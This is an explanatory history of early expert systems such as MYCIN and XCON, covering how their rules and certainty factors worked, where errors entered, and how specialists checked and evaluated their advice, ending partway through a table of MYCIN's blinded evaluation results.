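# Expert systems and the training of domain experts to check automated advice

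## What expert systems were, and why people still had to check them

An expert system is a computer program that gives specialist advice by applying an inference procedure to knowledge from human experts, most of it written as if-then rules. Researchers built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, companies adopted them in the 1980s, and the term mostly fell out of use in the 1990s. Each program covered a narrow subject, such as the structure of organic molecules, bacterial infections, or the parts needed for a working computer. Within its subject, a good one was usually right, but not always, so somebody who knew the field had to check each answer and accept or reject it. In 1985 David Woods, who studied how people work with machines, asked how well people can tell correct machine solutions from incorrect ones, and how that varies with their expertise.

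An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts and rules about the subject. The inference engine is a general procedure that compares the rules with the facts of the case, applies the ones that fit, and repeats this until it reaches a conclusion. A user types in the facts and reads the advice.

The rules were meant for people to read as well as for the machine to run. R1, a program that worked out which parts a customer's computer needed and where they went, had hundreds of them. In *The Formative Years* (1981), John McDermott, who wrote R1, translates one into English. Roughly, if the program is placing circuit boards, the next board is an interface for terminals, that board has no panel space yet, and enough slots of the right type are free, then the program should check the panel space. The full rule has eight conditions. A hardware engineer who had never written code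 could read it and object to it.

*Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) defines an expert system by its explicit knowledge rather than its performance, so an autopilot doesn't qualify even though it performs very well. Ordinary programs contain knowledge too. A payroll program, for example, embodies a good deal of tax law, but its programmers have decided in advance that it will use that law only to compute pay. If the same law were in an explicit knowledge base, a program could also use it to answer hypothetical questions, such as how much tax two more deductions would save.

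Systems that learn from data also differ from expert systems in that nobody writes their rules. A neural network that reads X-rays gets its behaviour from thousands of examples, so nobody can open it and find the line that produced a wrong answer. In an expert system, a specialist could at least look for the faulty rule, although this was difficult when several thousand rules interacted.

### From DENDRAL to XCON

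Histories of expert systems usually start with DENDRAL, which a group at Stanford University under the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum began around 1965. It proposed structures for organic molecules and tested them against spectroscopic data. Its experts included Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist, and Carl Djerassi, an authority on mass spectrometry. Chemistry textbooks of the time gave worked examples of how to interpret such data, but Bobrow and colleagues point out that they gave no systematic way to list all the possible molecules. The DENDRAL team had to develop new mathematics to do it.

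Feigenbaum concluded from this work that a program's power comes much more from the knowledge it contains about its subject than from its methods of reasoning. Earlier AI research, by contrast, had looked for general problem-solving methods that would work on any subject. Half a century later, he still held that knowledge was the power, telling a reunion of the field's pioneers that "it is not the reasoning that is the power" (transcript in the Computer History Museum's *AI*, 2018).

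Following this claim, researchers in the 1970s looked for fields where expertise was scarce and valuable, questioned the experts, and wrote down what they knew. MYCIN, also from Stanford, linked symptoms to infectious diseases and suggested treatment. INTERNIST-I, from the University of Pittsburgh, covered the much wider field of internal medicine and drew on the knowledge of one eminent diagnostician, Jack Myers. Bobrow and colleagues attribute the success of its successor, CADUCEUS, to the process Myers set up for building and testing the knowledge base, in which his best medical students collected the material. PROSPECTOR, from the research institute SRI International, applied the approach to economic geology. A geologist described a site, and the program rated its promise for particular kinds of ore.

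These were research projects. The program that persuaded companies to pay for expert systems was R1, which McDermott wrote at Carnegie Mellon University for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital let its customers choose components freely, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. For each order, Digital had to check that no components were missing and work out how they fitted together, and a typical system had about 90. R1 was the fourth attempt to automate this work, after conventional programs had failed.

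McDermott first visited Digital in December 1978. By April 1979 he had a prototype with about 250 rules, which had taken one person about three months to build and could configure simple orders correctly. He guessed that it held about half the knowledge it needed, but by the end of September it had about 750 rules. He attributed the underestimate to the special cases, which had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Digital began to use the program regularly in January 1980 (1981, according to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*) and renamed it XCON, for "expert configurer".

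The program kept growing. Bobrow and colleagues put it at about 3,500 rules in 1986, after more than 50 person-years of work. Of 2,500 added rules they analyzed, about 35 percent dealt with new types of computer, 15 percent dealt with new tasks such as laying out cables, and roughly half refined knowledge the program was already supposed to contain. Digital's engineers counted 6,200 rules in 1987, with half of them changing every year, and 10,129 in 1989.

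Middlesex University's teaching page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, gives the figures that most accounts repeat for Digital's use of the program: 80,000 orders by 1986, an accuracy of 95 to 98 percent, and savings reckoned at $25 million a year. Time states the $25 million as fact. Bobrow and colleagues had only heard ("we are told") that the program repaid its development cost every few months. A later claim of tens of millions of dollars a year came from inside the company, whose own specialists, Barker, O'Connor, Bachant and colleagues (1989), reviewed a decade of such work in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*. Only Digital could calculate the savings, so they are best treated as the company's claim. The claim is believable, because customers paid for their machines once the machines worked, and a missing part could delay that for a long time.

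XCON was usually right, but if its accuracy figure held across all 80,000 orders, it still got between 1,600 and 4,000 of them wrong.

### Boom and decline

For several years XCON was the only expert system in commercial use by which other companies could judge the technology's worth, and Time credits practical results of this kind with saving the young industry. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, describes how the American defence research agency cut its AI funding in the late 1970s, which sent researchers to industry for money. In 1981 Japan started its Fifth Generation project, a joint effort of government, universities and industry to make AI a reality by 1992. Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck published a book in 1983 warning Americans about the project. Feigenbaum had a financial interest in promoting the technology, as a co-founder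 of two expert-system companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. Phillips judges that the fears about Japan were unfounded but that the book did bring money into the field.

By the mid-1980s the programs had spread well beyond laboratories. Display text from 1985–86 in the Computer History Museum's archive describes one system for choosing a seed planter and another, NAVEX, for monitoring the console that tracked the space shuttle's position and speed on its way back to Earth, a job that otherwise took three operators. A 1988 Los Angeles Times review of *The Rise of the Expert Company*, by Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Penny Nii, accepted that AI was changing how some large American corporations worked and gave American Express as an example. Brad Allen, of the software company Inference, recalled at the 2018 meeting that his firm was taking in a million dollars a month almost as soon as it shipped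 its product, but he called that "an illusion because it was all early adopters."

The early adopters were mostly research departments, and the orders did not keep coming. When the pioneers discussed in 2018 what had gone wrong, upkeep was one of the main reasons they gave. Paul Harmon, who had written a newsletter on the industry, said that even a first-rate knowledge base would be out of date within a year or two. Feigenbaum said that keeping XCON current cost Digital $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars, because the products kept changing. That was small compared with savings of $25 million, but a company with a tenth of the savings and the same rate of change would have lost money. Bobrow and colleagues had already noticed in 1986 that some projects stopped abruptly once somebody worked out the cost of maintaining them.

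Getting the knowledge was also difficult. In 1987 Feigenbaum asked the president of Fujitsu's laboratories, a great enthusiast for AI, what message to take home to the United States. The president replied, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." The software tools for building expert systems helped less than their makers had hoped. Doug Lenat, who had advised Inference, recalled that customers typically began by switching off the advanced features of its product because they couldn't understand them. Denny Brown of Teknowledge said that his company's successful projects had needed people with Stanford master's degrees in AI.

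The programs were also hard to fit into a company's existing computing. Feigenbaum said his company had customers in Shell's research group, but when he approached the department that ran Shell's main computers, the manager thought he was crazy. Managers of such departments feared losing their jobs if anything new brought a system down. Several of those present also blamed the promises made about the programs. Allen spoke of hype, and said the first successes led to a hubris that the companies found very hard to recover from.

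Harmon thought there had never been enough of a market. A few companies needed expert systems, many more needed something simpler, and he had seen no sign of further demand in thirty years. Lenat and Peter Friedland of IntelliCorp flatly disagreed. Brown gave an example that supported them, a program to detect fraud or mismanagement at car dealerships that General Motors was financing. Shortly before the program's trial release, a dealer's bankruptcy cost the lender $8 million. The team ran the unfinished program on that dealer's old books and found that it would have flagged the trouble about a year ahead.

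The participants had founded, run or written about these companies, and founders are not neutral when they blame chief executives and timid computer departments. Phillips made a similar list nearly twenty years earlier (inexperienced managers, confusion between selling products and selling consultancy, software that didn't fit the clients' systems, expectations out of control), but she thanks Feigenbaum, among others, for ideas, so the two lists are not wholly independent. I put most weight on upkeep, because there is a figure to support it and the engineers were reporting it at the time.

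Outdated rules are also the cause that matters most to anyone who has to check advice, because the system applies them exactly as it did when they were correct.

The technique survived under other names. In the 2000s, several of the old vendors sold "business rules" software, which applies procedures already written in a bank's or government office's manuals. Harmon had heard that Wells Fargo alone had a team of 300 people working on such rules.

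### Why the programs advised and people decided

Nearly all of these systems were what people now call decision support, tools that recommend an answer and leave the decision to a person. Their builders designed them this way mainly because they knew the programs had gaps. One example is Pride, a Xerox system for designing the paper path inside copiers. Bobrow and colleagues, including Mittal, who worked on Pride, describe it as a designer's assistant and explain that some design knowledge would be missing at every stage of its development. When a design broke a constraint and none of the stored remedies worked, the program prompted the engineer for guidance.

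That arrangement works when the program reaches the gap and stops, but often it didn't stop. Bobrow and colleagues observe that in systems like MYCIN the explicit rules "often do not specify the limitations of that knowledge". Such a program could go beyond what its rules covered and print an answer that looked like all its others, and only a person who knew the field had any chance of noticing.

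Legal responsibility was another reason to have people check the advice. Doctors are responsible for the prescriptions they sign, and engineers for the drawings they sign, but a program could not hold a licence or pay damages. If a professional made the final decision, a hospital or company could install the program without changing who was responsible.

Professionals also had little wish to give up their decisions, and builders who wanted customers designed their programs accordingly. ONCOCIN, a Stanford program for managing cancer treatment, helped win doctors over by reproducing on screen the paper form they already filled in on the ward. The oil-services company Schlumberger built the Dipmeter Advisor to interpret borehole measurements of tilted rock layers, and found the first version too slow for the experts to tolerate. In its replacement, the user interface took up 42 percent of the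 memory, against about 30 percent for the rules and the inference engine together. Builders put a great deal of effort into keeping professionals in charge and content, though this doesn't prove that doctors or geologists would have refused a program that decided for them.

XCON was a partial exception. Digital tested it to see whether it could work "in place of human experts", and in ordinary use nobody checked every configuration as a doctor would check a treatment plan. This was workable because somebody still had to assemble and test the computer, so a missing part would show up on the factory floor and cause a delay. A doctor gets no such warning before a patient takes the wrong antibiotic. Even so, Digital kept its technical editors, who had done the configuring by hand, and Bobrow and colleagues report that the editors moved on to the more interesting problems. Digital also set up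 a group to handle error reports.

### Three jobs for the domain expert

A domain expert is someone with training and practice in the field that the advice concerns, such as a physician for MYCIN or a hardware engineer for XCON. Domain experts did three jobs for expert systems. These jobs are easy to confuse because the same person sometimes did all of them.

One of the experts' jobs was to supply the rules. A knowledge engineer, who questioned experts and wrote their knowledge down in a form the program could use, sat with them while they worked through real cases. Watching worked better than asking, because experts leave out what seems obvious to them. McDermott instead gave R1 some orders, showed the output to Digital's experts, and asked what was wrong with it. Each complaint led to a rule that fixed the problem, and usually to several more that the expert thought of in the process. The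 choice of expert also mattered. The Dipmeter team learned late in the project that the man whose knowledge they had encoded worked very differently from many of his colleagues.

Six experts also tested the finished program, R1, in October and November 1979 by examining its output for the 50 most recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them at a finer level of detail than human configurers worked at. McDermott's team corrected the errors after every ten orders, so the total doesn't cleanly measure how the program would have done without corrections. Bobrow and colleagues thought the best tasks for an expert system were those that took an expert an hour or two. Checking such a program's output at the pace of Digital's panel would have used up much of the time it was supposed to save.

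The third and last job fell to the expert as user, who had to decide whether to follow the program's recommendation on a live case, with little time and no panel. Users of machine-learned tools now do the same job, such as a radiologist whose software marks suspicious areas on a scan. So does everyone who asks a language model a professional question and has to decide whether to rely on the reply.

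### How to describe a good or bad check

Two rates measure how well a person filters the advice. The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the person rejects or corrects. If software approves 100 expense claims, ten of them wrongly, and a clerk stops seven of those ten, her detection rate is 70 percent. The false rejection rate is the share of correct recommendations that the person rejects. If she also rejects nine of the 90 sound claims, her false rejection rate is 10 percent.

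Either number alone can mislead. A clerk who sends everything back has a perfect detection rate but is useless as a checker. Overall accuracy misleads too, because a person who accepts every answer from a program that is right 97 percent of the time will also be right 97 percent of the time, while detecting none of its errors. When Digital's error group sorted incoming reports by cause, it needed categories for faulty rules, missing rules, wrong component data and bad input, and another for cases where the program had worked correctly and the person reporting the problem was confused.

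Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. A driver who stops reading road signs once the satellite navigation is on shows this bias, even when the directions are right. It can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as when someone accepts a spelling program's "correction" of a surname that was already right. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not report it, as when someone types "form" for "from", sees no red underline, and sends the letter. Omission errors are harder for a reviewer to catch because there is no recommendation to reject, and checking only what the tool has flagged will not reveal them.

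## How a rule-based system reaches its advice, and where errors enter

MYCIN's builders published a complete consultation, so readers can follow the program from its first question to its prescription. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces the session for a 34-year-old man with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Stanford doctors had treated him early in 1977 without MYCIN, and a user later ran his case through the program. After 43 numbered questions, MYCIN recommended two antibiotics.

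### Working backwards from the goal

Every consultation with MYCIN, the program Shortliffe wrote for his doctorate, began with rule 92. In outline, if some organism needed treatment and the program had also considered organisms that the laboratory had not grown, the program was to list the drugs likely to work and choose the best. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* traces what happened next. MYCIN first had to establish whether any organism needed treatment. Under rule 90, an organism needed treatment if it was causing significant disease, so the program next had to establish whether the disease was significant. It had five rules for this, including rule 38, which treated an organism as probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule could work out where a sample had come from, so the program asked the doctor.

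In backward chaining, the program starts from a conclusion it has to reach, finds the rules that could establish it, and makes each of their conditions a new goal, continuing until it gets to facts that somebody can type in. The doctor saw only a series of questions, each asked because the program needed the answer to apply a rule.

MYCIN prompted the doctor for laboratory results first and used its rules to deduce them only if the doctor didn't have them. For matters of judgement, such as whether an earlier drug had worked, it applied its rules first. It tested a rule's conditions in order and dropped the rule at the first one that failed. One wrong "no" could therefore eliminate both a rule and the later questions that might have exposed the mistake. "Unknown" had much the same effect, because the program skipped any rule whose conditions it could not establish.

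The man with meningitis was a fairly hard case because the laboratory had seen no bacteria in his spinal fluid under a microscope, so MYCIN had to infer the likely organisms from his circumstances. Its questions covered headaches, rashes, chest X-rays, alcohol and surgery. MYCIN applied several rules to the answers and concluded that the infection was bacterial. Question 35, whether he had caught the infection in hospital, came from rule 545. The rule's other five conditions already held: he had meningitis, the stain showed no organisms, the infection was bacterial, he had not had neurosurgery, and he was more than ten days old. The user answered yes, and the rule supplied evidence for several bacteria, most strongly *E. coli*. Question 39 was whether he had serious burns. He did, which added to the evidence for *Pseudomonas*.

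MYCIN then listed four bacteria that the treatment should cover: *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas*, *Klebsiella* and the pneumococcus. After a few questions about allergies, kidneys and weight, it recommended 3.5 grams of ampicillin every four hours and 119 milligrams of gentamicin every eight hours. When the user rejected ampicillin, the program offered penicillin with the gentamicin instead.

### The arithmetic of certainty

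Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, the physicians who supplied MYCIN's first rules, rarely claimed that a sign proved anything. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, they used phrases such as "lends credence to". The team therefore gave each rule and each fact a certainty factor, a number from −1 (disproved) through 0 (no evidence, or equal evidence for and against) to +1 (certain).

The system relied mainly on two calculations. A rule contributed its own factor multiplied by the lowest factor among its conditions. If two rules supported the same conclusion with positive contributions x and y, the combined factor was x + y(1 − x), so the second rule closed a fraction y of the gap between x and certainty.

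One of Shortliffe's examples is a rule for identifying streptococcus. If the organism takes up the violet dye of the Gram stain, is round, and grows in chains, there is evidence of 0.7 that it is a streptococcus. Say the laboratory is certain of the stain and the shape but only fairly sure about the chains. The doctor can type "chains (8)", which MYCIN converts to 0.8. The lowest of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8 is 0.8, so the rule contributes:

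0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

If a second rule, using the site of the infection, contributes 0.4, the total is:

0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.736

Suppose the doctor misreads the laboratory slip and types "clumps", and a matching rule takes clumps as evidence of 0.7 for staphylococcus. He adds no number, so MYCIN treats his answer as certain. The rule gives staphylococcus 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.7, while streptococcus keeps only the 0.4 from the second rule. The wrong organism now has almost the same factor as the right one had before. The factor measures how strongly the rules support a conclusion if the answers are true, not whether the answers are true.

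Deleting a rule can cause a similar error. Even with correct answers, streptococcus has only 0.4 without the rule about chains, so a rival with 0.45 from one mediocre rule would rank above it. Nothing on the screen would show that a rule was missing. The list of bacteria that MYCIN printed before its drug advice did not include certainty factors, so a doctor could not tell a badly supported entry from a well supported one without asking how the program had reached it.

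The same arithmetic appears in the real case. Rule 545 gave *E. coli* a factor of 0.75, and the last figure printed for a bacterial infection was 0.98. Multiplying the two gives 0.735, which rounds to the 0.74 that MYCIN reported for the rule.

A factor of 0.74 does not mean a 74 percent chance. Shortliffe writes that when only one of several hypotheses can be true, their factors cannot add up to more than 1. Yet in a printout in van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, the factors for the identity of a single organism are 0.74 for *E. coli*, 0.7 for *Bacteroides*, 0.4 for *Klebsiella* and less for several others, for a total of about 2.5. The factors also mixed different kinds of judgement. The rule about burns gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight partly because that organism is often fatal and resists most common drugs. A factor of 0.2 might mean that a sign raised the probability slightly,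 or that the rule's author was not sure the sign raised the probability at all.

Weak evidence also added up quickly. Ten rules of 0.2 each combine to 0.89. This is reasonable if the rules draw on ten separate findings, but not if several describe the same finding in different words. MYCIN's format made such double counting easy, because the team split a rule of the form "if A or B or C" into three rules. An expert might think that any of three signs deserved 0.4, and be surprised that a patient with all three scored 0.78.

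The team knew about these flaws by 1976 and left most of them in place because the advice was good anyway. MYCIN chose drugs to cover a group of likely organisms, so it did not have to name the single most likely one. In van Melle's sample case, one drug covered all four. When the developers altered the certainty factors, the program's performance changed little. For a doctor checking MYCIN, a missing rule or a false answer was therefore a greater concern than a factor of 0.6 that should have been 0.7.

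### Reasoning forwards in XCON

XCON worked mainly by forward chaining, which starts from the data. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* illustrates the difference with two rules, "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". A forward-chaining program that has A derives B and then C. A backward-chaining program starts with C as its goal and works back to whether A is true. XCON started from the customer's order. When a rule's conditions matched the half-finished configuration, the rule placed a board or added a cable, which made other rules applicable. This suits tasks where the answer has to be built rather than picked from a list. A doctor could tell from MYCIN's questions that the program was on the wrong track, whereas an engineer mostly saw XCON's result. But the result came with diagrams of where everything went, so an engineer could spot a board in an impossible slot more easily than a doctor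 could spot a bacterium that MYCIN had missed.

### Getting the knowledge in

MYCIN's rules came out of meetings in which Cohen and Axline would state some rules. Shortliffe would then quickly produce a working version of the program that showed them the consequences of those rules. The team had first considered storing the knowledge as a network of linked concepts, but the physicians found chains of rules easier to understand and criticize. The program had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

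Errors could enter both when an expert's knowledge was turned into rules and when a doctor answered the program's questions. Usually the expert stated a rule in English and a programmer turned it into code. Van Melle reports that backward chaining was often a stumbling block for experts new to the system, although they soon learned to arrange their knowledge to suit it. One of MYCIN's questions was whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate". The rules depended on the doctor at the keyboard and the expert who wrote them meaning the same thing by this word, so a careful doctor could enter a wrong answer while believing it was right. Rule writers could add an explanation, which appeared when the user typed a question mark, but the team admitted that it could not guarantee that this would remove the ambiguity.

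Experts also differed from one another. At Xerox, Bobrow and colleagues found that knowledge about moving paper through a copier was scattered among specialists in rollers, belts and vacuum transport. Some engineers produced plausible designs but couldn't analyze them, while others mostly analyzed their colleagues' designs. The differences were clearest on nonstandard problems. The builders of a knowledge base have to settle such differences or leave them out. Many of MYCIN's printed rules list a single author ("Yu" for both rule 545 and the rule about burns), and a reader can't tell from a factor of 0.5 whether another specialist would have chosen 0.2.

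Some knowledge was harder to get because nobody had ever put it into words. People use this tacit knowledge without being able to state it, much as cyclists keep their balance. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, points out that in fields without unifying laws, an expert who writes a rule may be isolating a piece of knowledge for the first time. Feigenbaum and others spoke of a "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" because getting knowledge out of people was slow and held back the rest of the work.

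Davis thought the usual question, "What should I know about the patient?", was too broad. It was easier to show an expert a case the program had got wrong, with the facts and rules it had used, and ask what he knew that was missing from the program.

### TEIRESIAS and the missing rule

His program TEIRESIAS did this for MYCIN. In the December 1975 session that Davis prints, MYCIN had analyzed the case of a patient with a blood infection and listed *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas* as the likely causes. The expert replied that the list should include *Klebsiella* and a type of *Proteus* instead of *Pseudomonas*.

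TEIRESIAS began with *Pseudomonas* and displayed the rule responsible, number 184. The rule applied to bacteria with a certain stain, shape and use of oxygen when their broader category was unknown, and its factor was only 0.3. The expert accepted the rule but objected that the category should have been known, since these were Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria. TEIRESIAS then displayed the two rules that might have established this and the condition on which each had failed. The expert agreed that both rules were correct and should have failed in this case, so the only remaining explanation was that a rule was missing.

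The expert typed in a new rule. TEIRESIAS misinterpreted its two lines of English as four conditions, and he deleted the extra ones. The program then displayed a message that most rules on this subject also mentioned how the organism had entered the body, and he accepted an added condition about the gut. When MYCIN reran the case, *Pseudomonas* disappeared from the results and both missing organisms appeared. The new rule corrected all three errors because a second rule had needed the information it supplied.

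Every rule that TEIRESIAS displayed in this search was correct, but the answer was wrong. A doctor who had asked MYCIN to justify *Pseudomonas* would have seen rule 184, found nothing wrong with it, and perhaps accepted the conclusion. The expert avoided this because he already had the right list of organisms in mind. He had to notice the error himself before TEIRESIAS could help him find its cause.

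The demonstration was also easier than real life. Davis created the fault himself by deleting a rule, chosen to show as many of the program's features as possible, and he was the "expert" in the transcript. The transcript is good evidence that the method could trace an error of this kind, but it doesn't show how often a practising physician would have spotted the error.

### What a person must know to notice each error

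Some wrong answers involve no fault in the program. MYCIN's rules were heuristics, methods that usually work but offer no guarantee. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* gives the example of a safe-cracker who listens for the tumblers instead of trying every combination. Even when experts write them well, such rules will sometimes give the wrong answer for a patient whose disease takes an unusual course.

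A user may enter wrong data. MYCIN calculated the dose of gentamicin at 1.7 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the man with meningitis weighed 70 kilograms, or 154 pounds. The program accepted a weight in pounds if the user typed the word "pounds". If the user had typed 154 without it, MYCIN would have calculated a dose of 262 milligrams instead of 119. Every rule would have worked correctly, so studying the rules would not have helped anyone catch the error. Somebody who knew the usual adult dose would have caught it, and so might a nurse who knew nothing about meningitis but had seen that the patient was not a huge man.

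Smaller errors in the input could also affect the advice. MYCIN treated a condition as false if its certainty factor was 0.2 or less, a threshold the team had chosen by trial and error to avoid pointless questions. If a doctor typed (2) after a doubtful answer, giving it a certainty of 0.2, MYCIN would not apply a rule that it would have applied if he had typed (3). He would have no reason to suspect this unless he knew about the threshold.

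To notice that a rule is missing, a person needs an independent answer, or at least a firm expectation of what belongs on the list. Davis's expert had to know that two organisms left off the list were plausible causes, and a doctor with that knowledge had less need of MYCIN. People who consult a specialist program because the case is outside their specialty are therefore poorly equipped to detect this kind of error.

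Rules may also conflict. Until about 1977, MYCIN kept separate totals for and against each hypothesis and subtracted one from the other. Eight or nine rules might bring the support for an organism to 0.999, but a single contrary rule of 0.8 then reduced the result to 0.199, just under the threshold, and the program stopped considering the organism. This occasionally led to wrong conclusions. Van Melle changed the formula for combining opposing values x and y, one positive and one negative, to (x + y) / (1 − the smaller absolute value), which gives about 0.99 in the same case. Both formulas reduce conflicting evidence to one number, so a doctor has to know what evidence there was on each side, and which finding should weigh more, to notice a bad result.

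Rules can also go out of date, as many of XCON's did and as the advice for the man with meningitis has. Strains of pneumococcus that resist penicillin spread widely in later decades, and doctors no longer rely on penicillin or ampicillin alone against that organism before they have test results. The checker needs recent knowledge, because even an experienced physician will agree with the rule if they learned the same practice in the same years as its author. Dates can help, and MYCIN could print a rule's supporting literature, which for one rule about fungal meningitis was an article from 1976. TEIRESIAS also made experts record why they had added a rule, because MYCIN's own experts had sometimes been astonished to find an old one there.

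The remaining source of error is a case that lies outside the program's subject altogether.

### Brittleness

Doug Lenat, who spent much of his career on this problem, used to tell a story about a program for diagnosing skin diseases. Someone answered its questions as if a rusty old car were the patient, reporting reddish-brown spots on the body, and the program diagnosed measles. It had no rule for checking that the patient was alive because its developers had never imagined that anyone would need one.

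This is usually called brittleness. The system fails abruptly on cases outside the knowledge it was given, with no sign that it has passed its limit. A human dermatologist also has limits, but she can usually tell when she has reached them, and she would know without being told that the car is not a patient.

No user would act on the advice about measles. Cases near the limits of the program's knowledge are more dangerous, because they resemble the ones it can handle. In 1984 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that MYCIN would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline for a patient with cholera. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient might well have died of dehydration first. MYCIN had rules about killing bacteria but none about replacing lost fluid. McCarthy assumed that the physician would know to treat the diarrhoea. Tetracycline does work against cholera, so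 a doctor who checked only that would have approved the prescription.

In 1975 MYCIN could record 65 kinds of fact about patients, cultures, organisms and drugs. Shortliffe called it "a dubious assumption at present" that these covered everything clinically relevant. A doctor who thought some other fact was important had no way to make the rules use it.

The lack of an underlying model is a deeper cause of brittleness than a shortage of facts. Bobrow and colleagues note that MYCIN had no model of how diseases produce symptoms or how treatments cure them. Its rules linked findings directly to conclusions. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that such links are a compressed form of an underlying model of disease, and that only the model can justify them. A physician who knows why hospital patients catch different bacteria than other people do can judge whether the reason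 applies to a man admitted yesterday, while Rule 545 uses only a yes or no answer. To detect a rule's limits, a person therefore has to know the reason behind it, which the program doesn't contain.

### What the knowledge engineers left out

Two outside observers thought that the omissions came from the way knowledge engineers understood knowledge. Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who spent years watching them work, argued in 1993 that they treated knowledge as a substance they could extract from an individual expert's head and transfer to a machine. They relied on interviews, although what people say about their work often differs from what they do. Much of a professional's competence lies in knowing whom to ask, which reports to distrust, and how things are really done on a ward, but the engineers did not regard this as knowledge, so they never wrote it down. Forsythe thought this helped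 explain why the programs failed so abruptly at their limits.

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, had reached a related view in the early 1970s by studying physicists who were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found that no laboratory succeeded from written instructions alone. The successful ones had all been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser. If physicists could not pass on a skill to other physicists in writing, a list of rules was unlikely to hold all of a specialist's skill either. Collins later argued that expert systems seem more capable than they are because their users make up for the systems' deficiencies, often without noticing. For example, a doctor works out what a question must mean, ignores a silly one, and prescribes the fluids along with the tetracycline.

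The engineers reasonably replied that they had never promised a copy of the expert. Patrick Suppes, a philosopher on Shortliffe's thesis committee, pressed the MYCIN team to say whether it was modelling how physicians do think or how they ought to think. The team answered that it was doing neither, and that it wanted a program that reached good decisions and that doctors could understand. The team also didn't depend on interviews alone, since experts could see what they had left out, for whatever reason, when real cases were run. According to van Melle, some experts felt that writing rules had made their own decisions more consistent. Lenat agreed that the programs lacked common sense but concluded that engineers should write down much more of it. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter everyday facts about the world by hand.

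The reply holds for the kinds of cases that experts had tried. People can discover missing knowledge only by running a case that needs it and recognizing that the answer is wrong, and users will bring cases that nobody tried. Collins's argument is more troubling for anyone who relies on a human check. If the user supplies part of the competence without anyone noticing, the same program is safer with a specialist than with a novice, and an evaluation with specialist users will make it look better than it is.

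### When there are no rules to inspect

Models that learn from examples are open to most of the same errors. Someone can enter a patient's weight incorrectly, the examples may lack a certain type of patient or reflect treatments that doctors have since abandoned, and a new case may be unlike any of them. But nobody can trace an error in such a model to a missing rule, as Davis did with MYCIN, because it has no written rules. Its builders can add examples and retrain it, but then they have to test whether answers that used to be right still are. A doctor who doubts a result has to judge it mainly against the patient and her own knowledge.

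## How specialists tested the systems before use

A doctor can check one doubtful answer against her own, but a hospital deciding whether to let its doctors use a program needs a standard for judging the program's answers over many cases. XCON's engineers had such a standard, because a computer with a missing cable doesn't work. MYCIN's developers looked for a similar one but did not find it.

*The Problem of Evaluation* compares two standards for judging MYCIN's advice, what turned out to be wrong with the patient and what experts would have recommended. The team chose expert opinion, so MYCIN was correct if it agreed with specialists who had the same information, even when the specialists were wrong too. The first standard would have counted some reasonable advice as wrong. For example, MYCIN might recommend drugs against the four most likely bacteria, and the laboratory might later grow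 a rare fifth one that no specialist expected. Patients also die on the best available treatment and recover on the wrong one. Using expert opinion is difficult, however, because specialists disagree with each other.

### Stuck at 75 percent

For his 1974 dissertation, Shortliffe asked five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford to review MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with bacteria in the blood. They approved just under 75 percent of it. In a second study, ten specialists, half of them from outside Stanford, reviewed 15 patients' charts and the advice of an improved MYCIN. Approval was again about 75 percent, and some reviewers took more than a year to return their forms.

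The team had wanted a majority of experts to approve the program's advice in at least 90 percent of cases before any doctor used it on patients. Nobody could tell whether the program got only 75 percent because of its own flaws or because specialists would not approve more than that from anyone. The reviewers also knew they were judging a computer, and one objected that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". The only way to tell whether this was a fair criticism of the advice or a general opinion about computers was to hide where the advice came from.

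### The blinded test

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested MYCIN by mixing its prescriptions with those of people. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten patients with meningitis from a county hospital's records. The cases had to be difficult and varied, with at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis and no more than three viral cases. The researchers summarized each case up to the point of treatment and ran the summaries through MYCIN without changing the program.

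The same summaries went to eight people at Stanford who had no connection with the project: five faculty specialists in infectious diseases, a fellow training in that specialty, a resident (a hospital doctor still in general training) and a medical student. They had unlimited time and could use any textbook. Each case had ten prescriptions, one from each of the eight, one from MYCIN and the one the hospital had actually given.

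The evaluators were eight specialists from other institutions who had published on the treatment of meningitis. They received the prescriptions in random order and a uniform format, and nobody told them that one prescriber was a program. For each case, each evaluator chose a treatment and then classified the ten prescriptions. A prescription was "equivalent" if it amounted to the evaluator's own choice, an "acceptable alternative" if it differed but the evaluator could accept it, and otherwise "not acceptable". The scores count both equivalents and acceptable alternatives as acceptable. With eight evaluators and ten cases, every prescriber received 80 ratings.

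| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
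| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
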